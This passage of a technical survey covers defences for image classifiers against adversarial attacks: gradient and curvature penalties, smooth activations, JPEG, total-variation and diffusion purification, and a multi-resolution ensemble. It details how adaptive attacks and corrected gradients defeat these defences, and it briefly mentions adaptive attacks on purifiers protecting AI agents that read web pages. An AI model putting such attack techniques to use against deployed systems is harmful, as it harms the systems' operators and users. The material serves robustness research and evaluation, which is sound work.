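Two other methods penalise the departure from linearity directly. In *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute the gradient at the image and again a short distance h away in the direction z of the gradient's sign. They penalise the squared change:

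‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖₂²

This term would not penalize a steep linear model at all, so it removes the conditions for masking without necessarily enlarging the margin relative to the slope.

In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin and colleagues search within the budget for the perturbation at which the loss differs most from its linear approximation. They then penalise both that difference and the change that the linear approximation predicts for the same perturbation. If both are small throughout the budget, the loss can't rise much. The search takes several gradient steps, so the method takes more computation than a single finite difference, but they report that it is much faster than ordinary adversarial training.

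Croce and Hein tested both models with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The curvature model kept about 38% accuracy and the local-linearity model about 53%, compared with 44% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. The networks differ in size, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the penalties. Still, the local-linearity model's accuracy under AutoAttack is better evidence of robustness than exists for the simpler gradient penalties.

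### Smooth activation functions

An engineer can also make the network's components smooth. Most image networks use ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its derivative jumps from 0 to 1. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, replace it with functions whose derivative changes gradually. One of them, Parametric Softplus, is

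f(x) = (1/α) log(1 + exp(αx))

With α = 10, it looks like ReLU with a rounded corner.

Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step attacks at ε = 4/255 and tested it with 200-step PGD. To find out where smoothness helps, they first kept ReLU in the forward pass and replaced its derivative with a smooth one only in the backward pass.

| Where the smooth function replaces ReLU | Robust accuracy |
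|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33.0% |
| Backward pass that creates training attacks | 34.5% |
| Backward pass that updates the weights | 35.8% |
| Both backward passes | 36.9% |
| Whole network, Parametric Softplus | 38.7% |
| Whole network, SILU | 42.3% |

SILU multiplies each value by a smooth switch between 0 and 1. It also raised clean accuracy slightly, from 68.8% to 69.7%.

Parametric Softplus gains 5.7 points, of which 3.9 come from the backward passes alone, in a model that still uses ReLU to classify images. About two thirds of the gain therefore comes from better training, and only the rest needs a smooth model. A separate test raised a parameter of the ELU function from 1, where the function is smooth, to 2, which gives it a sharper corner. Robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points over that range, but by at most 0.5 points for a version that stays smooth throughout.

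Running PGD for longer barely lowered accuracy, from 42.7% after 50 steps to 42.3% after 200. Accuracy dropped by more than 25 points when ε doubled and reached zero at 16/255, so the model passes the simpler checks for gradient masking. Smooth functions should also make the gradient more useful to the attacker, so they seem unlikely to make PGD fail. But Xie and colleagues didn't run AutoAttack on ImageNet, and Croce and Hein found that PGD with cross-entropy often overestimates robust accuracy by several points.

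A smooth activation function does not guarantee a more robust model. When Xie and colleagues used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, Softplus, GELU and SmoothReLU improved robust accuracy over ReLU by between 0.7 and 2.3 points, but ELU and SILU significantly reduced it, even though SILU had been the best choice on ImageNet. ELU and SILU also had higher training error, so the problem seems to lie in training.

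### Smoothing filters and feature maps

Two recent studies smooth parts of the network with a filter, as one would blur a picture. In one of them, *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025) used networks that combine neighbouring pixels with spatial filters and combine channels in separate layers. They left the spatial filters at their random starting values and trained only the channel layers. Smoothing the random filters first left clean accuracy unchanged and raised accuracy under the largest perturbations by over 25% in relative terms.

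The experiments used FGSM and PGD attacks, with PGD limited to two steps because more steps made the attack too strong for a useful comparison. This suggests that the gain would disappear under a full attack. Networks with random filters also resisted attacks better than fully trained ones, but this advantage disappeared when both had adversarial training. Filter smoothness was also a poor guide to robustness across models. The trained filters already covered mostly low frequencies, yet those networks were less robust than the ones with rough random filters.

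Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, add smoothing to adversarial training. Their block blurs each channel after the first convolutional or residual block, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original features. They tested robustness with PGD:

| Dataset | Adversarial training: clean | With smoothing: clean | Adversarial training: under PGD | With smoothing: under PGD |
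|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 79.9% | 80.3% | 67.7% | 66.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageNette | 70.8% | 66.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% |

Smoothing made almost no difference to robustness. The smoothing block adds the original features back, so fine detail can still pass through it. Bhusal and colleagues designed the block to improve saliency maps, which use the input gradient to show which pixels influenced a prediction. The maps did change less when noise was added to the image, and 58% of 65 participants found them the easiest to understand. As with the steady gradients in Durgule's experiment, the more stable gradient did not make the model more robust.

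The figures are useful only for comparing the models with each other. Bhusal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model at ε = 0.1, about three times the usual perturbation budget, and 54% accuracy at that budget would be far above what other CIFAR-10 models achieve.

### The standard a penalty has to meet

Adversarial training has improved greatly since Finlay and Oberman's comparison. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues trained a very large network on extra images from a generative model. It reached about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and about 94% on clean images. The gradient penalty's 41.3% is more than 30 points lower, even though it was measured under weaker attacks, but it comes from a much smaller network trained without extra data.

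Training at that level takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues balanced the size of the network against the amount of data to train a smaller model that narrowly beat the previous record with 20% less training computation. This reduction doesn't apply to the 74% model, which is much larger. Their measurements also suggest that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, partly because some perturbations within the budget make an image ambiguous to people too.

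A penalty could still be worthwhile if it gave similar robustness for less computation. Seven-step adversarial training took nearly six times as long as ordinary training in Finlay and Oberman's tests, and they cite earlier ImageNet runs that took over a week on dozens or hundreds of processors. But one-step adversarial training has removed most of the penalty's computational advantage. Xie and colleagues put its computation at about 1.5 times that of ordinary training, while the gradient penalty on ImageNet took 1.7 times as long. Making the case for a penalty today would require comparing it with one-step training under AutoAttack, using the same network, data and amount of computation.

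### Input dimension and gradient size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks Increases with Input Dimension* (2018), prove that networks for larger images start training with a larger gradient ℓ1 norm, which leaves more for the gradient penalty to reduce. They consider ReLU networks whose initial weights are random and independent, with mean zero and the usual scale. Each of the d input derivatives then has a typical size proportional to 1/√d, so the gradient's ℓ2 norm stays about the same as d grows, but its ℓ1 norm grows like d × 1/√d = √d.

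For a fixed ℓ∞ budget, the first-order effect of an attack therefore grows with √d. A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one, so the same change per pixel has seven times the effect. This holds for many network designs, so an engineer can't avoid it just by rearranging the layers.

The proof covers only random weights, and training can change the scaling. Suppose we enlarge an image by copying each pixel into a block of four. A linear model can keep the same score by dividing each weight equally among the four copies. The ℓ1 norm of the weights then stays the same, and so does the size of the smallest adversarial ℓ∞ perturbation. If the weights are instead random and independent, their ℓ1 norm doubles. Higher resolution makes a model more vulnerable only if training fails to exploit the similarity of neighbouring pixels.

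Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the growth with dimension persisted in trained networks, but that stronger regularisation reduced it. In Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy at the same ε rose with resolution, from 42.3% at 224 pixels to 44.1% at 380. Larger images also give the network more detail and more computation, so this result shows that other effects can outweigh the effect of dimension, but it doesn't refute the theorem.

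### The parameters needed for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), ask how large a model has to be to fit its training data smoothly. Let n be the number of training examples, d the input dimension and p the number of parameters. The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of the model's output anywhere. Under their assumptions, any model that fits the data more closely than the noise in the labels allows has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

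√(nd/p)

ignoring constants and logarithms. About n parameters can be enough to fit n examples, but a constant slope that doesn't grow with the data takes about nd.

The bound follows from counting functions. In high dimensions, the output of a function with Lipschitz constant K varies by only about K/√d across typical inputs, so the function is unlikely to fit random noise in the labels. The chance that one fixed function fits the noise in all n examples is about e^(−nd/K²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For one of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least about nd/K², so K must be at least about √(nd/p).

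CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. The bound on the slope is about four times as large with 10 million parameters as with 154 million. These numbers show the scaling and are not a recommended network size, because the bound leaves out constants and real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

The theorem assumes noisy labels, parameters of limited size, and inputs on which every smooth function stays close to its average (isoperimetry). Gaussian data have this last property, but nobody has established it for photographs. The bound also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise.

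A model's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope anywhere, but an attacker needs a steep slope near the image under attack, so a model with a large constant isn't necessarily easy to attack. In Finlay and Oberman's undefended CIFAR-10 network, the largest gradient norm they sampled was 122 and the average was 3. Adding parameters makes a smooth fit possible but doesn't guarantee that training will find one.

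## Cleaning the input before classification

Purification makes an input look more like natural data before it reaches the classifier. If g is the purifier and f the classifier, the full model is f(g(x)). An operator can add g to an existing classifier without retraining it. An evaluator has to attack both parts together, as with the blur in the linear example.

### Compression and total variation

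JPEG compression describes each small block of an image as a sum of cosine waves and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 10, a perturbation that raises a strength from 2 to 4 disappears, because both values round to 0. One that raises it from 4 to 6 gets bigger, because 4 rounds to 0 and 6 rounds to 10. The rounding also masks the gradient.

Guo, Rana and colleagues argued in 2017 that JPEG compression was a very effective defence. In the same year, Shin and Song bypassed it by making the compression differentiable. In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues tested JPEG on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Accuracy was 60.8% under an attack that ignored the compression, but 0.2% under one that took its gradient from a network trained to imitate JPEG. They also tested repeated compression, which they had earlier reported to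 be a stronger defence. With 50 rounds of JPEG, accuracy was 67.9% when PGD followed the gradient through all 50 rounds and 7.1% when it followed the gradient through one.

Total-variation minimisation states its smoothness prior openly. It replaces the input x with the image z that minimises

½‖z − x‖₂² + λ Σ |zᵢ − zⱼ|

where the sum runs over neighbouring pixels and λ sets the amount of smoothing. Take two neighbouring pixels, both at 0.5, and let an attacker change them to 0.53 and 0.47. With λ = 0.03, the minimum is back at 0.5 and 0.5. A real edge between 0.2 and 0.8 only shrinks slightly, to 0.23 and 0.77, whereas a strong blur would erase it. But if the attacker brightens both pixels to 0.53, the penalty is zero and the perturbation passes through unchanged. Smooth perturbations survive this filter for the same reason that they survive blurring. The repaired attacks by Athalye and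 colleagues, described earlier, reduced even the strongest image transformation of this kind to 0% accuracy.

### Learned priors

Total variation treats any flat grey image as perfectly natural. A generative model instead learns from examples what natural images look like. Defense-GAN (2018) uses a generator G that turns a list of random numbers u into a realistic image. The defence searches for the u that minimises ‖G(u) − x‖₂², where x is the input, and classifies G(u) rather than x. An attacker can bypass this search by looking for adversarial images only among those G can produce.

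Diffusion models have since largely replaced these generators. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list 20 purifiers in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. Of the 12 from 2022 or later, 11 use diffusion.

A diffusion model contains a network, the denoiser, that estimates the noise in an image. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses one in four steps:

1. Shrink the input slightly and add Gaussian noise n, giving √α·x + √(1 − α)·n. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the input survives.
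2. Estimate the noise with the denoiser, remove a small part of it, and add a little fresh noise.
3. Repeat the second step until no noise is left, which takes about 100 rounds on CIFAR-10.
4. Classify the result.

If the denoiser were perfect, the probability of getting a particular output z would be proportional to

p(z) · exp(−α‖z − x‖₂² / (2(1 − α)))

where p(z) is the density of natural images at z. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, give this formula as the usual justification for the defence. Its negative logarithm is a squared distance from x plus a penalty for looking unnatural, the same form as the total-variation objective. Here the penalty comes from data, and the purifier draws a random image instead of finding the single best one.

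The added noise doesn't fully hide a perturbation, so the denoiser has to remove the rest. Suppose that α = 0.9 and that pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 per value, about five times the change from a perturbation of 8/255. But over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 3.3, while the noise in any one direction is typically 0.32. The perturbation would therefore move a linear classifier's score about ten times as much as the noise does.

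*DiffAttack* (2023) reports that clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls as the purifier adds more noise, because the reconstructions become less faithful. Robust accuracy was highest with a moderate amount of noise. With little noise, the purifier takes few steps, so an attacker can compute the gradient more easily.

### Why the gradient is easy to get wrong

To differentiate through 100 denoising steps in the ordinary way, an attacker has to keep the internal values of all 100 network passes in memory, which is more than most graphics cards can hold. Early attacks approximated the gradient instead. Checkpointing computes the exact gradient in less memory by storing only the image after each step and recomputing those internal values during the backward pass.

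Kassis and colleagues found errors in every earlier checkpointing implementation they examined:

- A widely used software library rounded the time values of the denoising steps differently in the forward and backward passes. With DiffPure's usual settings, the resulting error was as large as the gradient itself.
- Guided purifiers pull the image towards the input at every step, using a gradient computed inside the purifier. Differentiating through this requires second derivatives, which standard software omits by default.
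- One attack stored images from a process with small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger.

The measurements of each error come from a single CIFAR-10 image, so the exact figures may not be typical. The gradient also varied a lot between draws of the noise. Earlier attacks usually averaged 10 to 20 draws, but the variation kept falling until about 64 draws were averaged.

MimicDiffusion's reported robustness depended most on these errors. It generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, so an attack that omits the guidance gradient has almost no gradient to follow. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. When Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients, AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞ lowered it to 25.78%, even though the classifier voted over 128 purifications of each image.

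### Randomness and repeated submissions

A diffusion purifier gives a different output each time, so its robust accuracy depends on how the evaluator scores it. Suppose an adversarial image fools the classifier on 30% of purifications. A test with one purification counts the image as a failed attack 70% of the time. An attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of causing at least one error. If the operator purifies each image ten times and takes a majority vote, the attack succeeds only about 5% of the time.

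Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that a single evaluation understates the risk from resubmission. Worst-of-ten scoring suits a spam filter that lets senders try again, but it overstates the risk for a system that accepts each image only once. Even without an attack, DiffPure's accuracy in the tests by Kassis and colleagues was 89.1% under worst-of-ten scoring and 91.0% under majority voting.

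These are successive estimates for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞:

| Attack | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with estimated gradients (original claim) | One purification | 70.64% |
| PGD with full gradients, averaged over noise | One purification | 46.84% |
| The same method in a later study | One purification | 45.83% |
| Attacker knows the noise in advance | Fixed noise | 16.8% |
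| AutoAttack with corrected gradients | Worst of ten | 17.19% |
| AutoAttack with corrected gradients | Majority of ten | 39.45% |

The first four figures are from Liu and Wei's summary in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Lee and Kim criticized the original evaluation early on, arguing in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) that its attacks were designed for adversarially trained models. *ADBM* (2024) reported the 45.83%, using an attack with checkpointing and many noise draws. The last two figures are from Kassis and colleagues, who used 256 images and reported no error bars. With so few images, the standard error is about 3 points at 39% accuracy, and the studies also used different classifiers, so only the large gaps are informative.

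Better gradients account for much of the drop. Under worst-of-ten scoring, DiffPure's accuracy against PGD with full gradients was 36.9% in the DiffHammer study and 17.2% in the corrected test. The correction also removed most of the advantage of attacks designed for diffusion. DiffHammer concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool, on the argument that averaging over all of them misleads the attack. With correct gradients, it did better than plain AutoAttack on only three of 256 images under majority voting on DiffPure, and clearly worse on GDMP, a guided purifier.

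Kassis and colleagues also prove that following the exact gradient shifts the purifier's outputs towards images that the classifier gets wrong. They conclude that the theory behind diffusion purification no longer holds. The proof shows how an attack can succeed, but it doesn't establish how large the perturbation must be, so the case against the defence depends on the measured accuracies. On ImageNet at 4/255, accuracy was 12–21% under worst-of-eight scoring and 30–33% under majority voting.

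### A low-frequency attack outside the usual budget

Kassis and colleagues dropped the ℓ∞ limit to defeat the majority vote. Their low-frequency attack passes the image through a chain of filters whose weights it adjusts separately at each pixel, so that neighbouring pixels change together. It limits the perturbation with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look. Under majority voting, this attack left DiffPure with at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet. *TARO* (2026) reran the attack on CIFAR-10 and got 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers. It reports much better results for its own purifier, but new defences often do well in their designers' own tests.

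Some of these perturbations may exceed 8/255 on individual pixels, so the results don't lower the 39.45% in the table. But they show that an attacker limited by appearance rather than by a norm can get past the defence.

### How much of the gain is real

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the clean originals. The average ℓ2 distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the purified images also looked less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity.

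Most of this movement comes from the purifier's own noise. When Liu and Wei fixed the noise and varied only the input within a small neighbourhood, the purifier shrank the neighbourhood's radius from 1.00 to 0.24. This compression makes the model more robust, and they found that the amount of compression predicts how much robustness remains once the noise is fixed. If the compression were equal in all directions, the smallest adversarial perturbation for a linear classifier would be about four times as long. But the purifier mostly preserves changes that lead from one natural-looking image to another, and an attacker can choose those changes.

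The rest of the measured robustness comes from randomness, which makes a good attack direction hard to find. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests this by telling the attacker the noise in advance, and concludes that the purifiers rely on randomness to evade attacks and can't really remove perturbations. That conclusion is a little too strong, given the compression that Liu and Wei measured. An attacker who knows the noise also has an easier problem than a real attacker, whose perturbation has to work on noise that hasn't been drawn yet. The 16.8% is therefore a good estimate of robust accuracy without the randomness, but it may understate the robust accuracy of a service that purifies each image once with secret noise.

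*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion purifiers on web pages that an AI agent reads as images, using an adaptive attack through every denoising step. Running the attack longer on 20 pages lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another. At ε = 128/255, on ten pages, the two purifiers still had 30% and 35% accuracy. A perturbation of that size can turn any page uniformly grey, so the attack was still missing perturbations that would have worked, unless guessing alone reaches that accuracy.

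### Compression that invents detail

Räber and colleagues studied a purifier that uses learned compression and is much faster than diffusion. In learned compression, one network encodes an image in fewer numbers and a second reconstructs it. The compressor's realism is how closely its reconstructions, taken together, match natural images. A realistic compressor fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where the encoding has lost it.

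Räber and colleagues began with a compressor called Hyperprior, which looked robust. After 400 steps of PGD at 16/255 in ℓ∞, a ResNet-50 behind it kept 77.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 79.2% without an attack. They then replaced the gradient through the compressor with a random vector, and accuracy was 76.6%, so the real gradient had been no more useful to the attack than noise. When they took the gradient from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy at 4/255 fell to 1%. An evaluator can run the random-vector test on any purifier with almost no extra effort.

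To isolate the effect of realism, they used CRDR, a compressor with an adjustable realism setting. These are the results for 400 steps of PGD on 5,000 ImageNet images:

| ε (ℓ∞) | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.1% | 62.0% |
| 2/255 | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| 4/255 | 7.7% | 19.2% |
| 8/255 | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 16/255 | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Higher clean accuracy accounts for only part of the advantage. At 4/255, accuracy under attack is 31% of clean accuracy with high realism and 17% with low realism. The advantage also held at every step count from 10 to 400, and a second adjustable compressor showed the same pattern at 10 steps.

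Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking doesn't explain this, mainly because the loss surface is about equally irregular at both settings. But its spread is about six times that of the classifier alone, so both settings probably mask the gradient to some extent. Other results suggest that the high-realism setting masks it more. At 8/255 with 10 steps, attacking the high-realism setting with its own gradient lowered accuracy to 23.9%, while using a gradient from a lower-realism setting lowered it to 21.2%. Borrowing a gradient didn't improve the attack on the low-realism setting. High-realism accuracy at 8/255 also fell from 24.4% after 10 steps to 7.5% after 200, and was still falling at 400.

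This is moderate evidence that realism adds some real robustness at small budgets, but weak evidence about how much. Räber and colleagues didn't report results from a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack or from repeated runs with different random seeds, and the 19.2% is only an upper bound. They also added the compressor, CRDR, to 11 leading ImageNet models that were already robust, and at 4/255 it lowered the robust accuracy of every one by 4 to 6 points.

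### The defender's computation and the attacker's

DiffPure with 100 denoising steps takes about 100 network passes to purify one image. Computing one gradient with checkpointing takes about 300, made up of 100 forward, 100 to recompute the stored steps and 100 backward. An attack with 100 steps and 10 noise draws per step therefore takes about 300,000 passes, compared with 200 for the same attack on an undefended classifier. If all passes take equally long, the defence multiplies the defender's computation by about 100 and the attacker's by 1,500. Majority voting over ten purifications raises the defender's multiple to about 1,000, close to the attacker's. The defender also has to purify every input, while the attacker needs computation only for the images under attack.

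The measured times differ just as widely. Räber and colleagues report that the diffusion purifier of Lee and Kim takes over an hour for 100 ImageNet images on a consumer graphics card, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds and the classifier half a second. Their attack on a nine-step version of the diffusion purifier took two days on two data-centre cards for 64 images, or about an hour and a half of card time per image, and lowered accuracy to about 20% at 8/255. At that speed, testing thousands of images is slow, but the attack is still practical for someone who needs only one.

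The long chain of denoising steps may not be necessary. *ADBM* reports 41.2% robust accuracy with 100 steps and 41.4% with one, using a sampler that adds no fresh noise during denoising. Clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 91.8% when the steps were reduced to one. A one-step purifier would eliminate most of the defender's computation, but it would also make the attacker's gradient much easier to compute.

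### Whether one purifier's failures carry over

An attacker may not need the gradient of the purifier in use. Wang, Zheng and colleagues used PGD averaged over noise to compute perturbations through a diffusion purifier with a fast sampler. They then tested the perturbations on eight other purifiers, including a simple averaging filter, JPEG, DiffPure and MimicDiffusion. At ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞, the perturbations succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without querying the target.

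This is far higher than the 8–20% at the same ε in the transfer attacks between undefended classifiers described earlier, but here the surrogate and the target shared the same classifier and differed only in the purifier. The shared classifier can't explain the whole gap, because perturbations computed through weak purifiers transferred poorly to diffusion purifiers even with the same classifier. A likely reason is that a perturbation that survives diffusion has to use patterns that look natural, and simpler filters let those through as well.

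An operator who keeps the purifier secret, or picks one at random for each image, therefore gains little if the attacker knows the classifier. The heavy computation needed to get a gradient through DiffPure's 100 steps is also less of an obstacle, since the attacker can compute perturbations on a faster purifier and reuse them. The results don't show how well the reused perturbations work when the classifier is also secret.

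## The multi-resolution ensemble defence, tested step by step

A defence can also give the classifier several blurred and noisy copies of an image at once, instead of cleaning the image. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) built such a defence for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images with 100 classes. They reported robust accuracy close to or above that of the best adversarially trained models, without any adversarial training. By the time they presented the work at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop, another group had reported that the defence had almost no robustness, and Fort had found a serious error in that group's attack.

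### Four copies and many classifiers

The defence processes each 32 × 32 image in five steps:

1. Make copies that are 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, and enlarge them all back to 32. Stacked together, they have 12 channels instead of three.
2. Add random noise to each copy, shift it by up to three pixels, and slightly change its contrast and colour.
3. Pass the stack through one network, a ResNet-152 that has already learned from ImageNet and then trained briefly on the small images.
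4. Read a separate prediction from each of many intermediate layers, using a simple linear classifier attached to the layer.
5. Combine these predictions with a rule called CrossMax.

The copies act as a smoothness prior. One pixel of the smallest copy covers an 8 × 8 block of the original, so a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel mostly averages out in that copy. To change all four copies, an attacker has to shift whole regions of the image. An ℓ∞ budget allows this, because it limits each pixel separately and lets a whole block move by ε together. The 32-pixel copy also keeps the fine detail that the others lose.

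As with DiffPure, the noise doesn't fully hide a perturbation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give the noise's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The noise's typical size along any one direction equals that strength, while a perturbation within 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.7.

The case for using intermediate layers comes from an experiment on a ResNet-152. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked its final layer at 8/255, the classifiers on most earlier layers still gave the correct class. Attacks on an early or middle layer also fooled mainly the layers near it. A perturbation made for one layer therefore doesn't automatically fool the others, but each attack targeted only one layer, so the experiment can't rule out a perturbation that fools them all.

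### CrossMax on a small table

The usual way to combine classifiers is to average their logits, but then an attacker can win by making a single classifier extremely confident. Suppose a picture shows a dog, and an attack has fooled only the late layer:

| Classifier | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle layer | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| Late layer (fooled) | 2 | 12 | 1 |
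| Average | 3.7 | 5.3 | 0.3 |

The average picks "car", although two of the three classifiers favour "dog".

CrossMax first subtracts each classifier's largest logit from its row, so that a classifier with large logits can't dominate. It then subtracts each class's largest remaining value from its column. Here the largest values in the three columns are 0, 0 and −3, so only the ship column changes. Finally, it takes the median of each column.

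| Classifier | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Middle layer | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Late layer (fooled) | −10 | 0 | −8 |
| Median | 0 | −2 | −3 |

"Dog" now wins, and raising the late layer's car logit from 12 to 1,000 wouldn't change that. For the layers of a single network, Fort and Lakshminarayanan use the second- or third-highest value instead of the median.

Both subtractions and their order affect robust accuracy. In a test on ten separately trained networks at ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 4% with the median alone, 22% with both subtractions in the order above, and 0% with the order reversed.

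The same example shows how CrossMax can obstruct a gradient attack. The final dog score is exactly 0 as long as at least two classifiers rank "dog" first, however narrowly, so its derivative is zero. The final car score depends on the early layer's car and dog logits but not on the middle layer's. The attacker could also win by making the middle layer rank "car" first, and this might take a smaller perturbation, but the gradient of the car score doesn't show how to do it. With dozens of layers, the one that supplies the median or the k-th highest value can change from step to step, which changes the gradient abruptly. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this switching as an advantage because it makes the attacker chase a moving target, but it is also a typical cause of gradient masking.

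### The claims and how they were scored

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for models with random components, which runs two kinds of APGD in turn. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. The "headline" columns show the figures they compare with other models, and the "final stage" columns show the accuracy they list for the second APGD attack.

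| Model | CIFAR-10: headline | CIFAR-10: final stage | CIFAR-100: headline | CIFAR-100: final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies only | 41.4 | 21.9 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| With layer classifiers and CrossMax | 53.1 | 43.8 | 46.3 | 30.1 |
| Three such models combined | 71.9 | 68.8 | 48.2 | 37.3 |

The widely quoted robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 are for three complete models combined with CrossMax. The best adversarially trained models on a public leaderboard had 73.7% and 42.7%, respectively. Adding a little one-step adversarial training raised the ensemble's accuracies to 78% and 51%.

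AutoAttack normally counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack, so the headline figure should be no higher than the final-stage one. The difference probably comes from the noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan define robust accuracy as the accuracy on attacked images when they are passed through the network again. The network draws new noise each time, so an image that fooled it once may not do so again. As with diffusion purifiers, this score suits a system that accepts each image only once, but here the attack may also have stopped at a lucky draw instead of searching for a more reliable perturbation. The stricter count moves the CIFAR-100 model from five points above the leaderboard's best to five points below it.

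The samples were also small, because a detailed test of 1,024 images took several hours on a data-centre graphics card. The CIFAR-10 figure of 72% comes from 128 images and has a standard error of about four percentage points.

To check for gradient masking, Fort and Lakshminarayanan replaced the second-highest value with an ordinary average on a CIFAR-100 model with light adversarial training. Robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 39.1%. They argue that accidental masking would have caused a much larger fall. But both versions kept the random noise and the two subtractions, so the gradient could have been misleading in both. A fall of 19 points is also what one would expect if taking the second-highest value masked part of the gradient. A more informative test is to compute perturbations on the simpler version and try them on the complete one.

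### The evaluation in order

Ensemble defences had a poor record in such tests. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) studied ensembles trained so that a perturbation that fooled one member would not transfer to the others. It found that the leading attacks overestimated the robustness of these defences. Its own attack, which reweights the members, reduced the robustness of most of them to nearly 0%.

Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and colleagues (2024) evaluated the new defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (this is not the Zhang of *Smooth Adversarial Examples*). They first checked whether its gradients were usable. Plots of the loss near test images showed a spiky surface, as expected if CrossMax keeps switching between layers and the noise keeps changing. They then used the test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which plants a perturbation that a working attack should find. The attack found it 60% of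 the time, but the test requires 95%.

A 40% failure rate makes the reported robustness unreliable, but it doesn't measure the true robustness. If every image had an adversarial perturbation and the attack missed 40% of them, a model with 87% clean accuracy would still appear to have 35% robust accuracy. The evaluators needed a better attack to get closer to the true value.

They built it in stages:

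1. They ran PGD on the complete defence, with all its obstacles in place.
2. They removed CrossMax, computed perturbations on the simpler model, and transferred them to the complete defence. Without CrossMax, an attack can get a gradient from every layer at once, for example by averaging their logits.
3. They averaged the gradient over the defence's random choices.
4. They tuned the attack further.

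Over the whole sequence, robust accuracy fell from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from 100 test images per dataset and ten runs. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of the noise, but using so few images still leaves an uncertainty of about three points, which is small compared with the falls of 51 and 34 points.

AutoAttack's version for random models already allows for noise by averaging gradients, but Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran it with CrossMax in place. Averaging misleading gradients doesn't help if they share the same fault. This may explain why a standard attack suite missed so many perturbations that a combination of familiar fixes then found.

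The remaining accuracy could reflect a small real gain, since an undefended network would normally be near zero at this budget. But it is only an upper bound, and on CIFAR-10 it is far below the 44% that the 2017 model by Mądry and colleagues retained under AutoAttack.

### The error in the first version

The first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, reported robust accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) explains why that result was invalid.

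The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code kept the perturbed image within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But each new round treated the previous round's output as the original. If a pixel starts at brightness 100 out of 255, a correct attack can never raise it above 108. The faulty attack could raise it to 108 in the first round and 116 in the second, and reach the maximum of 255 by the 20th.

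Fort found the problem while trying to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of the perturbation. His results didn't match the published ones, so he examined the evaluators' code and measured the perturbation after each round. It was 8/255 after the first round, about 15.8/255 after the second, 23.6/255 after the third and 30.5/255 after the fourth. After 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, or 20 times the stated bound. Perturbations that large would defeat any classifier, so the near-zero accuracy wasn't evidence about this one's robustness.

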